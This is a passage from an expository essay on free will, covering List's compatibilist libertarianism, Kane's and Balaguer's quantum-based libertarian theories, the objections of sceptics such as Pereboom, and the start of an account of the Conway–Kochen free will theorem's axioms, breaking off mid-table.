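The microstate always fixes the person's state. Philosophers say that the person's state *supervenes* on the microstate, meaning that it cannot differ unless the microstate does. But the person's state doesn't fix the microstate, because the particles can be arranged in two ways while she stands at the fork.

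List applies one definition of determinism to both columns. A level of description is deterministic if no two possible histories agree up to some time and then diverge. The particle level is therefore deterministic, since its two histories differ from the start, but the person's level is not, since both of her histories begin at the fork and then separate.

He treats possibility the same way. Something is possible at a given time if it happens in at least one history that matches actual history up to that time. Suppose the world is actually in microstate 1. No history of the particles that begins with 1 contains 4, so 4 is physically impossible. But one of the person's histories begins at the fork and continues to the right, so going right is possible for her. List's own diagram has more states and covers five moments, but it works the same way.

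Wright (2022), a critic of the view, agrees in *Compatibilist Libertarianism* that an indeterministic higher level can supervene on a deterministic lower one. But the higher level can also be deterministic. If microstates 1 and 2 had both led to 3, for example, the woman's next step would have been determined at both levels. List accepts that a deterministic psychology would take away free will, but he sees little reason to expect one, because genes, upbringing and education explain only part of the variation in how people behave. He calls his position "compatibilist libertarianism" because it requires indeterminism in the description of agents but allows determinism in physics.

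### Why the description of persons should count

The toy model doesn't settle which column to use when asking what the woman can do. List argues for the second column from the principle that the best guide to what exists in any domain is the best science of that domain. He thinks the best science of human action is some psychologically refined version of decision theory, which represents an agent as choosing from a set of options. The options she doesn't take also matter, since adding or removing one can change which of the others the theory predicts she will take. List concludes that people really have several options, just as physicists conclude that there really are electrons.

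Physics can't replace these theories in practice. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* in 2026, List pointed out that he and Carroll had agreed weeks earlier when to talk. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that both would turn up, but nobody could have predicted it from the molecules in their bodies.

List also appeals to the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of the word "can", on which it always means "can in view of" something, which the context usually supplies. A Londoner can take the train to Paris in view of the timetable, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. List thinks that when a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, the judge means in view of the man's capacities as an agent, not the complete physical history of the world. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks that philosophers still underrate this kind of defence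 and often confuse it with the conditional analysis.

An open future is not enough for free will, since a tossed coin has one too. List also requires that the agent have beliefs and goals, and that her mental states cause what she does. None of these conditions requires consciousness, so he is willing to say that companies have free will and that some AI systems might.

### Carroll's version

Carroll had defended a similar view long before the podcast. Carroll (2011) points out in *Free Will Is as Real as Baseball* that baseball and temperature appear nowhere in the fundamental theory of particles, but it would be silly to deny that either exists. Each belongs to a description that works well at its own scale. Carroll thinks that the best description of human beings probably includes choices, and that choices are real in the same sense. He presents this as a conjecture that further knowledge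 of the brain could overturn.

Carroll objects that the consequence argument "mixes levels of description". A being that knew the exact state of every atom could in principle predict what people will do, but people will never have that knowledge, so they need a theory that works without it. Such a theory treats the past as settled because the past leaves records and memories. The future leaves none, so the theory can treat it as something people influence. Carroll traces this difference to the low entropy, or high degree of order, of the early universe.

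Unlike List, Carroll doesn't think free will requires indeterminism at any level. In 2011, he also relied on the limits of human knowledge, which List refuses to do. On the podcast, Carroll suggested that a coin toss is indeterministic for people because they don't know how the coin will land. List objected that this makes the openness sound like mere ignorance, and said he meant a real feature of the world at that level. Carroll replied that he liked List's version better.

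Carroll and Parola's *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) helps to show what a theory of persons would look like in the toy model. It proposes that a higher-level theory emerges from a lower-level one if two procedures give the same answer, at least approximately. The first lets the microstate evolve and then describes the result in higher-level terms. The second switches to the higher-level description at the start and lets that evolve by its own law. From microstate 1, the first procedure gives "left". The second starts from "at the fork", and no deterministic law could take that state to "left" when the microstate is 1 and to "right" when it is 2.

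Carroll and Parola allow for laws that give only probabilities, and such a law would work here. If half of the people at such forks are in microstate 1, the law "left with probability one half" correctly predicts what a crowd will do. But it leaves out the fact that a particular woman is in microstate 1, which would determine which way she goes.

### Whether the openness is only ignorance

Taylor Cyr and Parker Gilley press this point in *No Easy Compatibilism*. Someone who knew only the psychological facts could not predict which way the woman would go, but in their view this reflects only the limits of the psychological description. They add that decision theory requires only that options be possible as far as anyone knows. List considered this reading in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019) and rejected it as more complicated, and further from the theories' literal meaning, than the view that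 agents really face several options.

List also argues that scientists use coarse descriptions to find patterns that finer detail would hide, not only because they lack information. He told Carroll that if only the finest description captured what is real, wars and unemployment would be unreal too.

List is right that the openness in the toy model doesn't depend on what anybody knows. A being that knew every microstate would still agree that standing at the fork is compatible with going left and with going right. But this is a fact about a kind of state, and it may not be true of each instance. An unscratched lottery card is compatible with winning and with losing, even if someone knows what is under the foil, but a particular card with a losing symbol there cannot win.

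List could answer that any good theory of lottery cards includes the symbols, while no good theory of choice includes the positions of molecules. That is a good reason to leave the microstate out when explaining why the woman went left, but less clearly a reason to leave it out when asking whether she was able to go right.

### Whether she can go right

According to Cyr and Gilley, a woman in microstate 1 has no genuine alternative to going left. Their argument has five steps:

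1. The physical state of the world at any time fixes the state of every person at that time. This is supervenience, which List accepts.
2. If determinism is true, the physical past and the laws fix every later physical state.
3. So the physical past and the laws also fix what each person later does.
4. If somebody can do otherwise all the same, then the past and the laws, taken together, do not limit what people can do.
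5. List must therefore deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, as traditional compatibilists do. He doesn't acknowledge this, or give a reason for it.

In the toy model, the past would have to have been different for the woman to go right, since she does so only in a history that begins with microstate 2. List's view is therefore related to the backtracking compatibilism described earlier, on which people can do things that they would do only if the past had been different. Cyr and Gilley compare the woman to someone playing a video game. Two next scenes look possible to the player, but the program's current state leads to only one. A player who found this out would be right to conclude that the other scene had never been available.

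The objection is awkward for List because he makes a similar complaint about his rivals. On the podcast, he said that for conditional compatibilists, he could have had tea instead of coffee that morning only if the world had been a little different, whereas he wants to say that tea was open to him at the moment of choice. But in his own model, too, he has tea only if the world was a little different beforehand. Sekatskaya (2024) explains in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* that classical compatibilists consider worlds in which the agent's psychological state is different. List instead keeps that state the same and varies only the particles.

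List's main reply, in *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019), is that the argument makes a category mistake by mixing the level of physics with the level of agents. "Nobody has a choice about" is a phrase for describing agents, but van Inwagen applies it to statements about the physical state of the whole world. Cyr and Gilley answer that people plainly can have a choice about physical facts. Somebody who presses a button at CERN may have a choice about whether there is an electron in the collider. They also don't think it begs the question to bring physics into a discussion of agents, since List himself holds that the physical facts fix the facts about agents.

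*Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* (Birch, 2020) shows that the argument can be stated in a slightly enlarged version of List's framework. Birch first objects that List's definition of what is possible for an agent requires a match only with the *person's* past. Incompatibilists think the physical past matters too, so Birch regards List's model as a precise picture of compatibilism, not an argument for it.

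Birch then pairs each history of the particles with a history of the person, and proposes that a pair is open to an agent only if both histories match the actual past. The pair in which the woman goes right contains "2, then 4", which doesn't match a past containing microstate 1, so that pair is not open to her. Using this rule, Birch derives the conclusion that nobody can do otherwise. The four premises are determinism with supervenience, the fixed past, the fixed laws, and the fixed way a person's states depend on microstates.

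Birch expects List to object that the rule redefines "can", which List applies only to persons. Birch replies that people often apply the word to physical events, as when someone says that she cannot stop a virus mutating. But he admits that a compatibilist may simply reject the rule. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, claims to need less than Birch does, deriving the impossibility of doing otherwise from assumptions to which he thinks List is already committed.

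So the woman can go right given her psychology, but not given her microstate. Everyone in this dispute can accept both statements. They disagree about which one matters for free will, and the toy model can't settle that.

### Responsibility and flukes

Wright doubts that List's argument from science can settle it either. Decision theory explains what people choose, given their goals. It isn't meant to explain when they deserve blame, so the options it needs may not give people the control that responsibility requires. Everyday psychology does connect blame with the ability to do otherwise. But Wright thinks its success supports only the freedom needed to explain how people behave, which may not be enough to justify blaming them.

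List asks readers to imagine that a scientific journal reports that the universe is deterministic. He thinks releasing all murderers from prison in response would be an overreaction, and that his theory explains why. That may be so, but Frankfurt's followers could say the same without claiming that the murderers could have done otherwise.

Another objection is that List's view brings back the problem of luck. If the woman's character and reasons are the same whether she goes left or right, her choice seems to be a fluke. List replies by distinguishing what is possible for a person from what is rational for her. When Martin Luther refused to take back his criticism of the Church, he could have given in, but only refusing fitted his convictions, so his choice was no accident. This reply works well for Luther but helps less with someone whose reasons are evenly balanced, because nothing in the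 description of the person then explains why she went left. The microstate explains it, but List excludes the microstate from the description of her choice.

### Sehon and Markosian

Cyr and Gilley bring the same charge against two other philosophers. Scott Sehon holds that people explain actions by their goals and not by their causes. For him, "Jane is going to the café to meet her friend" isn't a disguised statement about events in her brain. He also identifies free actions with goal-directed ones. Incompatibilists say that the past and the laws "completely fix" what Jane does. Sehon replies that if this means they completely explain her action, it is false, because her goal explains it too. If it means only that they causally explain it, he denies that this takes the action out of her control.

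Cyr and Gilley reply that the threat does not depend on explanation. If determinism is true, the past and the laws *imply* that Jane goes to the café, whatever best explains her going. They cite a case from Alfred Mele in which Martians use rays to produce all of Norm's bodily movements, always in line with his intentions. Norm's behaviour serves his goals, so it seems to count as free on Sehon's view. Yet given his intentions and the rays, Norm cannot do anything else.

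Ned Markosian proposes that an action is free if the agent herself causes it, where causation by a person is something more than causation by events. If Imran passes the salt because Yasmin asked him to, earlier events may have determined that he would. But Imran is also a cause of the action, so Markosian thinks it is partly up to him. Markosian concludes that such cases are exceptions to rule beta, which says that if we have no choice about the past and the laws, and no choice about the fact that they lead to an action, then we have no choice about the action.

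Cyr and Gilley object that Imran still has only one possible future, even if he is one of the causes of his action. If the past and the laws are fixed, he will pass the salt, and will cause himself to pass it. They are also puzzled that Markosian attacks the consequence argument, since he denies that moral freedom requires the ability to do otherwise. Markosian thinks this denial is easier to accept once people see that Imran himself causes the action, but Cyr and Gilley find no argument for that claim.

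They do see a way forward for all three philosophers. List, for example, might show that the role of options in psychology gives a new reason to think that the actual past does not limit what people can do. This would support a premise that backtracking compatibilists have had to defend on other grounds.

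## Libertarian theories that place free will in quantum events

Unlike List, most libertarians think free will requires the future to be open in the physical world itself, and some look for that openness in quantum events in the brain. Robert Kane spent half a century developing the best-known theory of this kind. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) concedes that several worthwhile kinds of freedom, such as freedom from coercion, are compatible with determinism. He uses "free will" to mean a further power, that of being the ultimate creator of one's own purposes.

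### Kane's torn decisions

On Kane's account, a person is ultimately responsible for an action only if she is at least partly responsible for anything that was sufficient to bring it about. If her character and motives were sufficient, she must have helped to form them by earlier choices. This seems to lead to Galen Strawson's endless series of earlier choices, but Kane thinks the series can stop at choices that had no sufficient cause or motive, which he calls self-forming actions. Only these actions have to be undetermined. Luther's character may have left him no alternative to defying the Church, but he still acted of his own free will if he had formed that character partly through self-forming actions.

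Self-forming actions happen when people are torn. Kane's example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and get help, but she also wants to make her sale. Kane suggests that something like this then happens in her brain:

1. The conflict stirs up chaos in the relevant regions, which makes them sensitive to undetermined events in single neurons.
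2. Two networks of neurons are at work. The input of one is her moral reasons for stopping, and the input of the other is her ambitious reasons for going on. Each network's activity is an effort to make one of the two choices.
3. The networks are connected, so that each is a source of undetermined noise for the other. Her desire to get to the meeting makes it uncertain whether her effort to help will succeed, and the reverse.
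4. One network reaches a threshold of activity, and reaching it is her choice.

Kane argues that the businesswoman is responsible whichever network wins. He compares her to a husband who swings his arm down on his wife's glass table, meaning to break it. Undetermined events in his nerves make it a matter of chance whether he hits it hard enough. If the table breaks, Kane argues, chance does not excuse him, because he succeeded in doing what he was trying to do. The businesswoman is trying to do two things, so whichever she does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as her own.

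The comparison has a weak point, because chance affects only whether the husband carries out an intention he has already formed, whereas it affects which intention the businesswoman ends up with. Kane recognises the difference, and his answer depends on her really making both efforts at once. Leigh Vicens proposed a model without the double effort, in which it is undetermined which reason the woman selects as her motive. *Kane is Not Able* questions whether this makes the choice any more intelligible.

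Kane (2021), in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, gave up the claim that the efforts happen at the same time. He now uses van Inwagen's example of John, who is wondering whether to steal from a church poor box. John badly needs money and knows the church is usually empty on weekday afternoons, but he also knows the money is for people who may need it more than he does. At some point his reasons favour stealing, though not decisively, and he makes an effort to choose it. His moral qualms create the indeterminism that may defeat this effort. If the effort succeeds, he decides to steal. If it fails, he has decided nothing yet, not even to leave the money alone, and will probably go on thinking.

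The theory also gives Kane a reply to Frankfurt. He accepts that people can be responsible for acts they could not have avoided, but he concludes that examples like Frankfurt's don't show that people could form their own characters without ever having had alternatives. In Pereboom's version, a device implanted in Joe, a tax evader, will make him cheat if a moral reason occurs to him. If no such reason occurs to Joe, he isn't torn, and if one does, the device takes over, so he makes no self-forming choice either way.

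### Agent causation and Balaguer's alternative

Older libertarian theories often relied on agent causation. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, describes this as the view that agents themselves have a fundamental power to cause actions, without anything causing them to use it in one way rather than another. When a businesswoman stops to help a victim, for example, she herself causes the action, and her causing it does not reduce to causation by events such as her feeling sorry for the victim. Philosophers used to regard agent causation as an oddity that libertarians had invented for their own purposes. According to Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*, a growing number now take seriously the idea that things, and not only events, are fundamental causes.

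Kane also says that agents cause their choices, but he means only that a person is a complex system that guides its own processes towards a goal and corrects errors on the way. He illustrates this with Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to save his own life and realises that he could do so by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally, because he was not guiding what happened. Such guidance is possible whether or not determinism is true, so Kane's theory needs only the kinds of causation that compatibilists also need.

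Mark Balaguer's theory assumes much less about the brain than Kane's. In *Libertarianism*, Balaguer (2023) imagines Ralph, who is torn between chocolate pie and apple pie and orders chocolate while still feeling torn. If each choice had a probability of about one half, given the complete state of the world and the laws of nature, and nothing outside Ralph's conscious reasons and thought influenced which one he made, then Ralph chose consciously and for his own reasons, and nothing made him choose as he did. Balaguer thinks this is enough for Ralph to have controlled the choice.

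Balaguer agrees that quantum events in Ralph's brain settled which pie he ordered, but he rejects the objection that Ralph therefore didn't settle it. He takes a decision to be an event in the brain, and such events to be made up of quantum events. If the quantum events that settled the matter were parts of Ralph's decision and not earlier causes of it, then the decision itself settled which pie he ordered.

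Balaguer considers it an open scientific question whether any real decisions are like Ralph's. He doesn't think the feeling of being free is evidence either way, since it would be surprising if people could detect subatomic indeterminism by intuition. He also doesn't think anyone can infer that such decisions exist from the belief that people are morally responsible.

### The replayed decision

In van Inwagen's version of the luck objection, God replays a decision many times. If Ralph is deciding whether to order chocolate or apple, he would order each about 50 times in 100 replays, with exactly the same thoughts and feelings beforehand. Chance, rather than Ralph, then seems to account for the difference.

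Balaguer replies that Ralph does the choosing in every replay. Since he is torn, one should expect him to choose differently in different replays. This seems right, and it shows that both choices would be Ralph's, but it may not show that he controls which one he makes.

Kane admits that indeterminism reduces control but denies that it reduces responsibility. He imagines three assassins who each shoot a prime minister dead. Undetermined events in the arm gave one a 50% chance of hitting his target and another an 80% chance, while the third was certain to hit. Nobody would scale their prison sentences to these odds, giving them 50, 80 and 100 years. Kane adds that people never control their neurons individually, even to swing an arm. They control large processes, which can succeed even if some neurons behave unpredictably. The assassins, however, resemble the husband more than the businesswoman,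 since all three had already decided to kill.

The revised theory gives Kane another reply. If God replays John's first effort to choose stealing, John decides to steal in some replays and goes on thinking in the others, so exactly the same reasoning never leads straight to the opposite choice. But if each replay runs for another hour, John has the money in some of them. In others, his effort fails, he thinks more about the people the money was for, and he goes home without it. The revision seems to postpone the luck without removing it, because nothing about John before the first effort explains why he ends up a thief in one replay and not in another.

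Kane grants that every self-forming choice is arbitrary to some degree, because the reasons are never conclusive. He compares the person making one to a novelist whose heroine faces a crisis before the novelist has fully worked out her character. The story so far limits what would make sense for the heroine to do, but doesn't determine it. In his view, people who form themselves are both author and character, and they can say that they had good enough reasons and that they will find out later whether they chose well. This plausibly explains how an undetermined choice could be reasonable, but the objection was about control. A person can make a reasonable choice without having controlled whether she made that one or another reasonable one.

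Compatibilists who use the luck objection may have a problem too. Mackie (2018) points out in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance* that most of them are unsure whether determinism is true but sure that people have free will, so they must think that free will could survive indeterminism. They can easily say that Alan freely decided to buy a book even if there was a real chance that he would drop dead before deciding. It is harder to say what they should think if there was a real chance that he would *choose* to do something else. If that chance would have made him unfree, their confidence in free will depends on physics. Mackie thinks compatibilists can meet this challenge, but not trivially.

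### A million duplicates

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that indeterminism gives organisms room to act. The arrangement of atoms in a person's brain at one moment allows several different arrangements at the next, and on his view the organism, with its own mental processes, settles which one comes about. Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, replies that quantum mechanics leaves less room than Mitchell needs, because the Born rule fixes how probable each outcome is. Goff is himself open to free will and has a theory on which particles are agents.

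Goff imagines that he is about to decide whether to water Susan, his Madagascan dragon tree. He supposes that the Born rule gives a 90% chance that his particles will end up arranged as they would be if he watered her. He then imagines that someone makes a million exact physical duplicates of him. About 900,000 of them will water the plant and about 100,000 will not. If the experimenter makes another million, the numbers will be about the same.

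"About" allows for very little variation here. If the duplicates' decisions are statistically independent, the standard deviation of the number who water the plant is

√(1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 300,

so roughly 95 experiments in 100 will give a number between 899,400 and 900,600. Goff thinks that if the decision were entirely up to each duplicate, the totals should vary far more than this. He concludes that probabilities constrain choices as much as deterministic laws do, since a deterministic law is just one that gives some outcome a probability of 1.

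That conclusion is too strong. Unlike a probability of 1, a probability of 0.9 leaves each duplicate able to do either. The consequence argument doesn't carry over to this case either, because the probability doesn't imply that the watering will happen. Even if nobody has a choice about the probability, someone may still have a choice about the watering. But a more modest version of the objection survives. Barry Loewer argued in 1996 that earlier physical events fix the probabilities of quantum events, just as they fix the events themselves in a deterministic world. That leaves an agent only the individual outcomes to settle, and she has to settle them without changing the statistics.

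The best libertarian answer is that the 90% probability comes from the agent. Goff's brain is in the state it is in partly because he is fond of his plant, and if he disliked it the figure would be lower. The Born rule gives the strength of his own inclination rather than imposing a quota on him from outside, which fits Kane's view that reasons incline people without forcing them. A million people who are all inclined nine to one towards watering a plant should behave much as Goff's duplicates do. This explains the stable total without denying that each duplicate made a choice, but it doesn't explain how any particular duplicate settled whether to water the plant, so the luck objection remains.

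Masi (2023), in *Quantum Indeterminism, Free Will, and Self-Causation*, denies that random outcomes show a lack of purpose. An encrypted picture looks like noise to anyone without the key, even though someone made it deliberately. Masi argues that "random" in physics describes what one can predict, not whether an agent is behind the outcome. The point is fair, but someone with the key can recover the picture, and nothing comparable lets anyone read a person's purposes from the quantum events in her brain. And if her purposes are physical, all her duplicates share them, so those purposes can't explain why some duplicates water the plant and others don't.

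Other libertarians suggest that the Born rule has exceptions. Goff follows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who thinks that laws of physics describe what happens when nothing else interferes. If people have a power of choice that doesn't reduce to physics, their choices can depart from the 90% without breaking any law. Whether they have such a power is a question about the brain, and Goff acknowledges that some philosophers think there is strong evidence against it.

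The neurophysiologist John Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed, more specifically, that an intention briefly raises the probability that nerve endings release their chemical messengers, at hundreds of thousands of endings at once. Esfeld (2000), in *Is Quantum Indeterminism Relevant to Free Will?*, grants that this requires no new force and breaks no conservation law. But if intentions regularly raise the probabilities, then the probabilities given by quantum mechanics are incomplete. Esfeld concludes that someone who links free will to quantum events must either accept the quantum probabilities as complete, which makes decisions look random, or amend physics. He doesn't rule out an amendment, but thinks it should rest on evidence rather than on a prior theory of the mind.

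In *Quantum randomness and free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth (2010) note that a will that changed the probabilities would in principle conflict with special relativity. Suppose Alice and Bob measure their entangled electrons along the same direction. If Alice could get "up" nine times in ten by an effort of will, and the outcomes stayed opposite as usual, Bob would get "down" nine times in ten. She could then send him a message faster than light. Nayakar and Srikanth think that noise in the brain would hide such effects in practice. That would protect the theory from refutation but also make it very hard to confirm.

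Svetlichny (2012), in *How Free Will Could Will*, seeks a way for free will to act without changing the Born rule. The rule gives the probabilities of "up" and "down" once the direction of the measurement is fixed, but it gives no probability for the choice of direction. Svetlichny suggests that free will operates by making such choices, called choices of basis, inside the brain. He calls the model speculative. It would need an account of what counts as a measurement in the brain, and physicists don't agree on what counts as one even in the laboratory.

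### Whether quantum events affect decisions

All of these theories require quantum events to affect what people decide. The standard source of doubt about this is the physicist Max Tegmark's *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000). Decoherence is the process by which a system's surroundings destroy the observable signs that it is in a superposition, a combined state such as "up" and "down" together. A firing neuron differs from a non-firing one in the positions of about a million ions. Tegmark calculated that collisions with nearby particles would destroy a superposition of firing and not firing in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells where Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff think quantum computation takes place, he calculated about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second,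 at least ten billion times longer.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had used the wrong model of microtubules. They calculated that quantum coherence would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and argued that shielding inside the cell might extend this. In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect observed at room temperature. This is evidence that some quantum effects can survive in biological structures, but not that they influence the firing of neurons.

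Tegmark's figures are a more serious problem for Penrose and Hameroff than for Kane. A quantum computer in the brain would need superpositions that last. Kane needs only chance events with large enough effects, so it doesn't matter to his theory how quickly a superposition gives way to one outcome, as long as the outcome is random. Kane cites the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who wrote in 2009 that there was no evidence of entanglement in the nervous system, but that one could not rule out tiny quantum fluctuations that chaos amplifies until they affect decisions. The philosopher Robert Bishop adds that such amplification doesn't require chaos, because it can occur in any system in a broad class that seems to include the brain.

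The possibility that quantum events influence decisions has not been ruled out, but that is a weak reason to believe they do. Neurons are noisy, but much of the noise may come from the thermal motion of molecules, and no experiment has traced a decision to a quantum event. Conway and Kochen suggest that human freedom derives from the freedom of particles in the brain, but their suggestion lacks the same evidence. *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will* (2021) argues that free will could have evolved by natural selection, because in a world that really branches, an agent's choices affect how many options it has later. But this explanation works only if brains can use quantum chance.

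Even if an experiment traced a decision to a quantum event, neuroscientists could not tell from the result whether the decision was undetermined, which is part of Balaguer's question. Bohm's deterministic theory makes the same predictions for such an event as textbook quantum mechanics.

They might, however, find that something earlier in the brain determines decisions. Balaguer discusses an experiment in which John-Dylan Haynes scanned people's brains while they chose whether to press a left or a right button. Activity in two regions predicted their choice seven to ten seconds before they were conscious of deciding. But the predictions were correct only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two regions are also associated with making and storing plans, and Balaguer suggests that perhaps a fifth of the people had unconsciously planned which button to press. If the scans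 predicted these people perfectly and the rest no better than chance, the overall accuracy would be 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, which matches the result. The experiment is therefore compatible with undetermined decisions, though it isn't evidence for them.

### The sceptics' case

Derk Pereboom argues that even if quantum chance affected people's decisions, it would not give them the control they need. He imagines a woman whose moral reasons favour one option and whose self-interest favours the other equally strongly. On theories like Balaguer's, only events are causes, and the events before her decision make both options equally probable, so they don't settle which one she chooses. No other cause could settle it, so she doesn't settle it either. Pereboom calls this the disappearing agent objection because the agent has no role in settling what she decides. The equal probabilities make the problem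 easier to see, but the earlier events would also leave the outcome unsettled if the probabilities were 90% and 10%.

Randolph Clarke answers that the woman settles the matter in making the decision, and need not have done so beforehand. Pereboom replies that the decision can't cause itself, and that on these theories control has to be a form of causation. Balaguer would drop that requirement. He agrees that indeterminism doesn't actively produce control, but says it prevents an outside influence on the choice that would destroy control. He thinks a conscious choice that comes from a person's reasons, and that nothing else brings about, is worth having even if some philosophers want more. Alfred Mele also rejects Pereboom's objection in *On Pereboom’s Disappearing Agent Argument* (2017).

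The sceptics have a good point that indeterminism adds no control, if control is the power to settle which choice is made. A second woman could have the same divided reasons, but with an unnoticed, determined event in her brain causing her to choose one option over the other. The first woman is free of that influence, but she has no extra means of bringing about one choice instead of the other.

Agent causation would supply such a power. According to *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), Pereboom accepts that it may provide the control that responsibility requires, but thinks it cannot be reconciled with our best physical theories. Goff's duplicates illustrate the difficulty. If agents are causes in addition to the physical ones, it is surprising that their choices match the physical probabilities so closely. Since Pereboom also rejects compatibilism,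 he concludes that people don't have the free will that would make them deserve blame.

Gregg Caruso holds the same position, which he calls hard incompatibilism. Carroll (2026) explains in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* that Caruso doesn't deny that people make choices. In *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026), Caruso argues that belief in free will encourages anger and harsh punishment, and that love, friendship and virtue can survive without it. He would still hold people responsible to protect others and improve future behaviour, but not because wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

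## The free will theorem of Conway and Kochen and its proof

In *The Free Will Theorem* (2006), John Conway and Simon Kochen assumed that experimenters can freely choose which measurement to make, and proved that the outcomes of certain measurements on elementary particles are then free in the same sense. Most libertarians reason in the opposite direction, starting from physics and asking whether it leaves room for free choices. Conway and Kochen strengthened their result in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008, in print 2009), where they wrote that if humans have free will, then particles have "their own small share of this valuable commodity".

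"Free" here means only "not a function of earlier events". One thing is a function of others if they leave only one possibility for it, as the radius of a circle does for its area. According to the theorem, if nothing in the past fixes which measurement an experimenter makes, then nothing in the past fixes the particle's response (Conway and Kochen's word for the outcome of a measurement).

The proof uses no probabilities and very little physics. It needs two predictions of quantum mechanics, which Conway and Kochen call SPIN and TWIN, and one assumption based on relativity, which they first called FIN and later replaced with MIN.

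### Squared spin and the SPIN axiom

Measuring the spin of a spin-1 particle, such as an atom of orthohelium (one form of helium), has three possible outcomes, +1, 0 and −1, whereas an electron's spin has two. The theorem is about the square of the spin-1 outcome, which is 1 for +1 or −1 and 0 for 0.

An experimenter can measure the square of the spin without measuring the spin itself. Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, describes an apparatus based on an experiment that E. Wrede published in 1927. The usual apparatus sends particles through an uneven magnetic field, which separates all three spin values, +1, 0 and −1. An uneven electric field affects +1 and −1 alike, so it only separates particles with spin 0 from the rest.

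The SPIN axiom concerns three directions at right angles to one another:

- SPIN: measurements of a spin-1 particle's squared spin in three perpendicular directions always give 1, 0, 1 in some order.

In other words, exactly one of the three outcomes is 0. A particle cannot have definite spins in several directions at once, but the squares of its spins in the x, y and z directions can all be definite together, as a short calculation shows. Quantum mechanics represents each measurement by a matrix. *The “Free Will Theorem” of Conway & Kochen* (Wheeler, 2009) starts with a matrix for the spin in the x direction whose rows are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, −i) and (0, i, 0). Multiplying this matrix by itself gives one with 0, 1, 1 down the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The squares for the y and z directions are also diagonal, with entries 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0.

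Diagonal matrices give the same product in either order, which in quantum mechanics means that the three measurements don't disturb one another. The entries in matching positions give the possible sets of outcomes, which are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), each adding up to 2. Kochen points out that a single measurement of the x square minus the y square can therefore replace all three. A result of 1 means the zero is in the y direction, −1 means it is in the x direction, and 0 means it is in the z direction.

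### The TWIN axiom

Physicists can in principle prepare two spin-1 particles in an entangled state whose total spin is zero:

[(+1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) − (0)(0)] / √3.

This state has the same form for every direction. As with entangled electrons, measurements along the same direction give opposite values, and opposite values have the same square. Conway and Kochen use only part of this fact:

- TWIN: suppose Alice measures the squared spin of her particle in three perpendicular directions x, y and z, and Bob measures the squared spin of its twin in one direction, w. If w is one of Alice's three directions, Bob's outcome is the same as hers for that direction.

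For example, if Alice gets 1, 0, 1 for x, y and z, and Bob chooses y, he gets 0. If he chooses a direction that is not one of hers, TWIN does not constrain his outcome.

### Why MIN replaced FIN

The remaining axiom ensures that Bob's choice of direction makes no difference to Alice's outcome, and the reverse. In 2006, Conway and Kochen used this one:

- FIN: there is a finite upper limit to the speed at which information can travel.

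Information can travel no faster than light. Conway and Kochen imagined Alice on Earth and Bob on Mars, at least five light-minutes away, so that both have time to choose a setting and see the outcome while their experiments remain spacelike separated.

Angelo Bassi and GianCarlo Ghirardi objected that it was unclear what counted as "information". They asked whether it included the random collapses in theories like GRW, which might perhaps have instant effects at a distance without carrying a signal. Conway and Kochen answered that they had applied FIN only to the settings that experimenters choose and the outcomes that appear on a screen. *Non-contextuality and free will in modal quantum theory* (2010) agrees that the proof uses nothing from FIN except that neither outcome depends on the distant choice. The new axiom covers only that:

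- MIN: suppose Alice's and Bob's experiments are spacelike separated. Then Bob can freely choose any one of 33 particular directions, and the response of Alice's particle does not depend on his choice. Independently, Alice can freely choose any one of 40 particular triples of directions, and the response of Bob's particle does not depend on hers.

Conway and Kochen justify MIN by the fact that observers disagree about the order of spacelike separated events. For some observers, Alice's outcome is already a visible spot on a screen when Bob makes his choice. If his choice affected her outcome, he would be changing the past. For other observers, Bob's experiment comes first, so by the same reasoning her choice cannot affect his outcome. The argument is strong if no observer's ordering is more correct than any other's. Bohm's deterministic theory violates MIN because it allows distant settings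 to affect outcomes.

MIN combines two assumptions that *Constraints on determinism* (Cator and Landsman, 2014) separates. The first is that every combination of settings and particle states is possible. The second, parameter independence, is that the outcome on one side does not depend on the setting on the other, given the full state of the particles. Kochen's *Born's Rule, EPR, and the Free Will Theorem* (2017) replaces MIN with another axiom, LIN, which separates the physical assumption from the experimenters' freedom. LIN stands for "Lorentz invariance", the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion.

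### The Kochen–Specker result

A natural idea is that the particle always has a definite squared spin in every direction, and measurement only reveals it. Every direction would then have a value of 0 or 1. Opposite directions would have the same value, because reversing a direction only changes the sign of the spin. SPIN would require exactly one 0 in every triple of perpendicular directions, so two perpendicular directions could never both have the value 0. Conway and Kochen call an assignment with these properties a 101 function.

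Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that no 101 function exists for a certain set of 117 directions. Conway and Kochen later found a set of 31, the smallest that Kochen knew of in 2022. The free will theorem uses a set of 33 that Asher Peres discovered, because its symmetry makes the proof shorter. Each direction runs from the origin to a point, and the points follow four patterns:

| Pattern | Another example | Number of directions |
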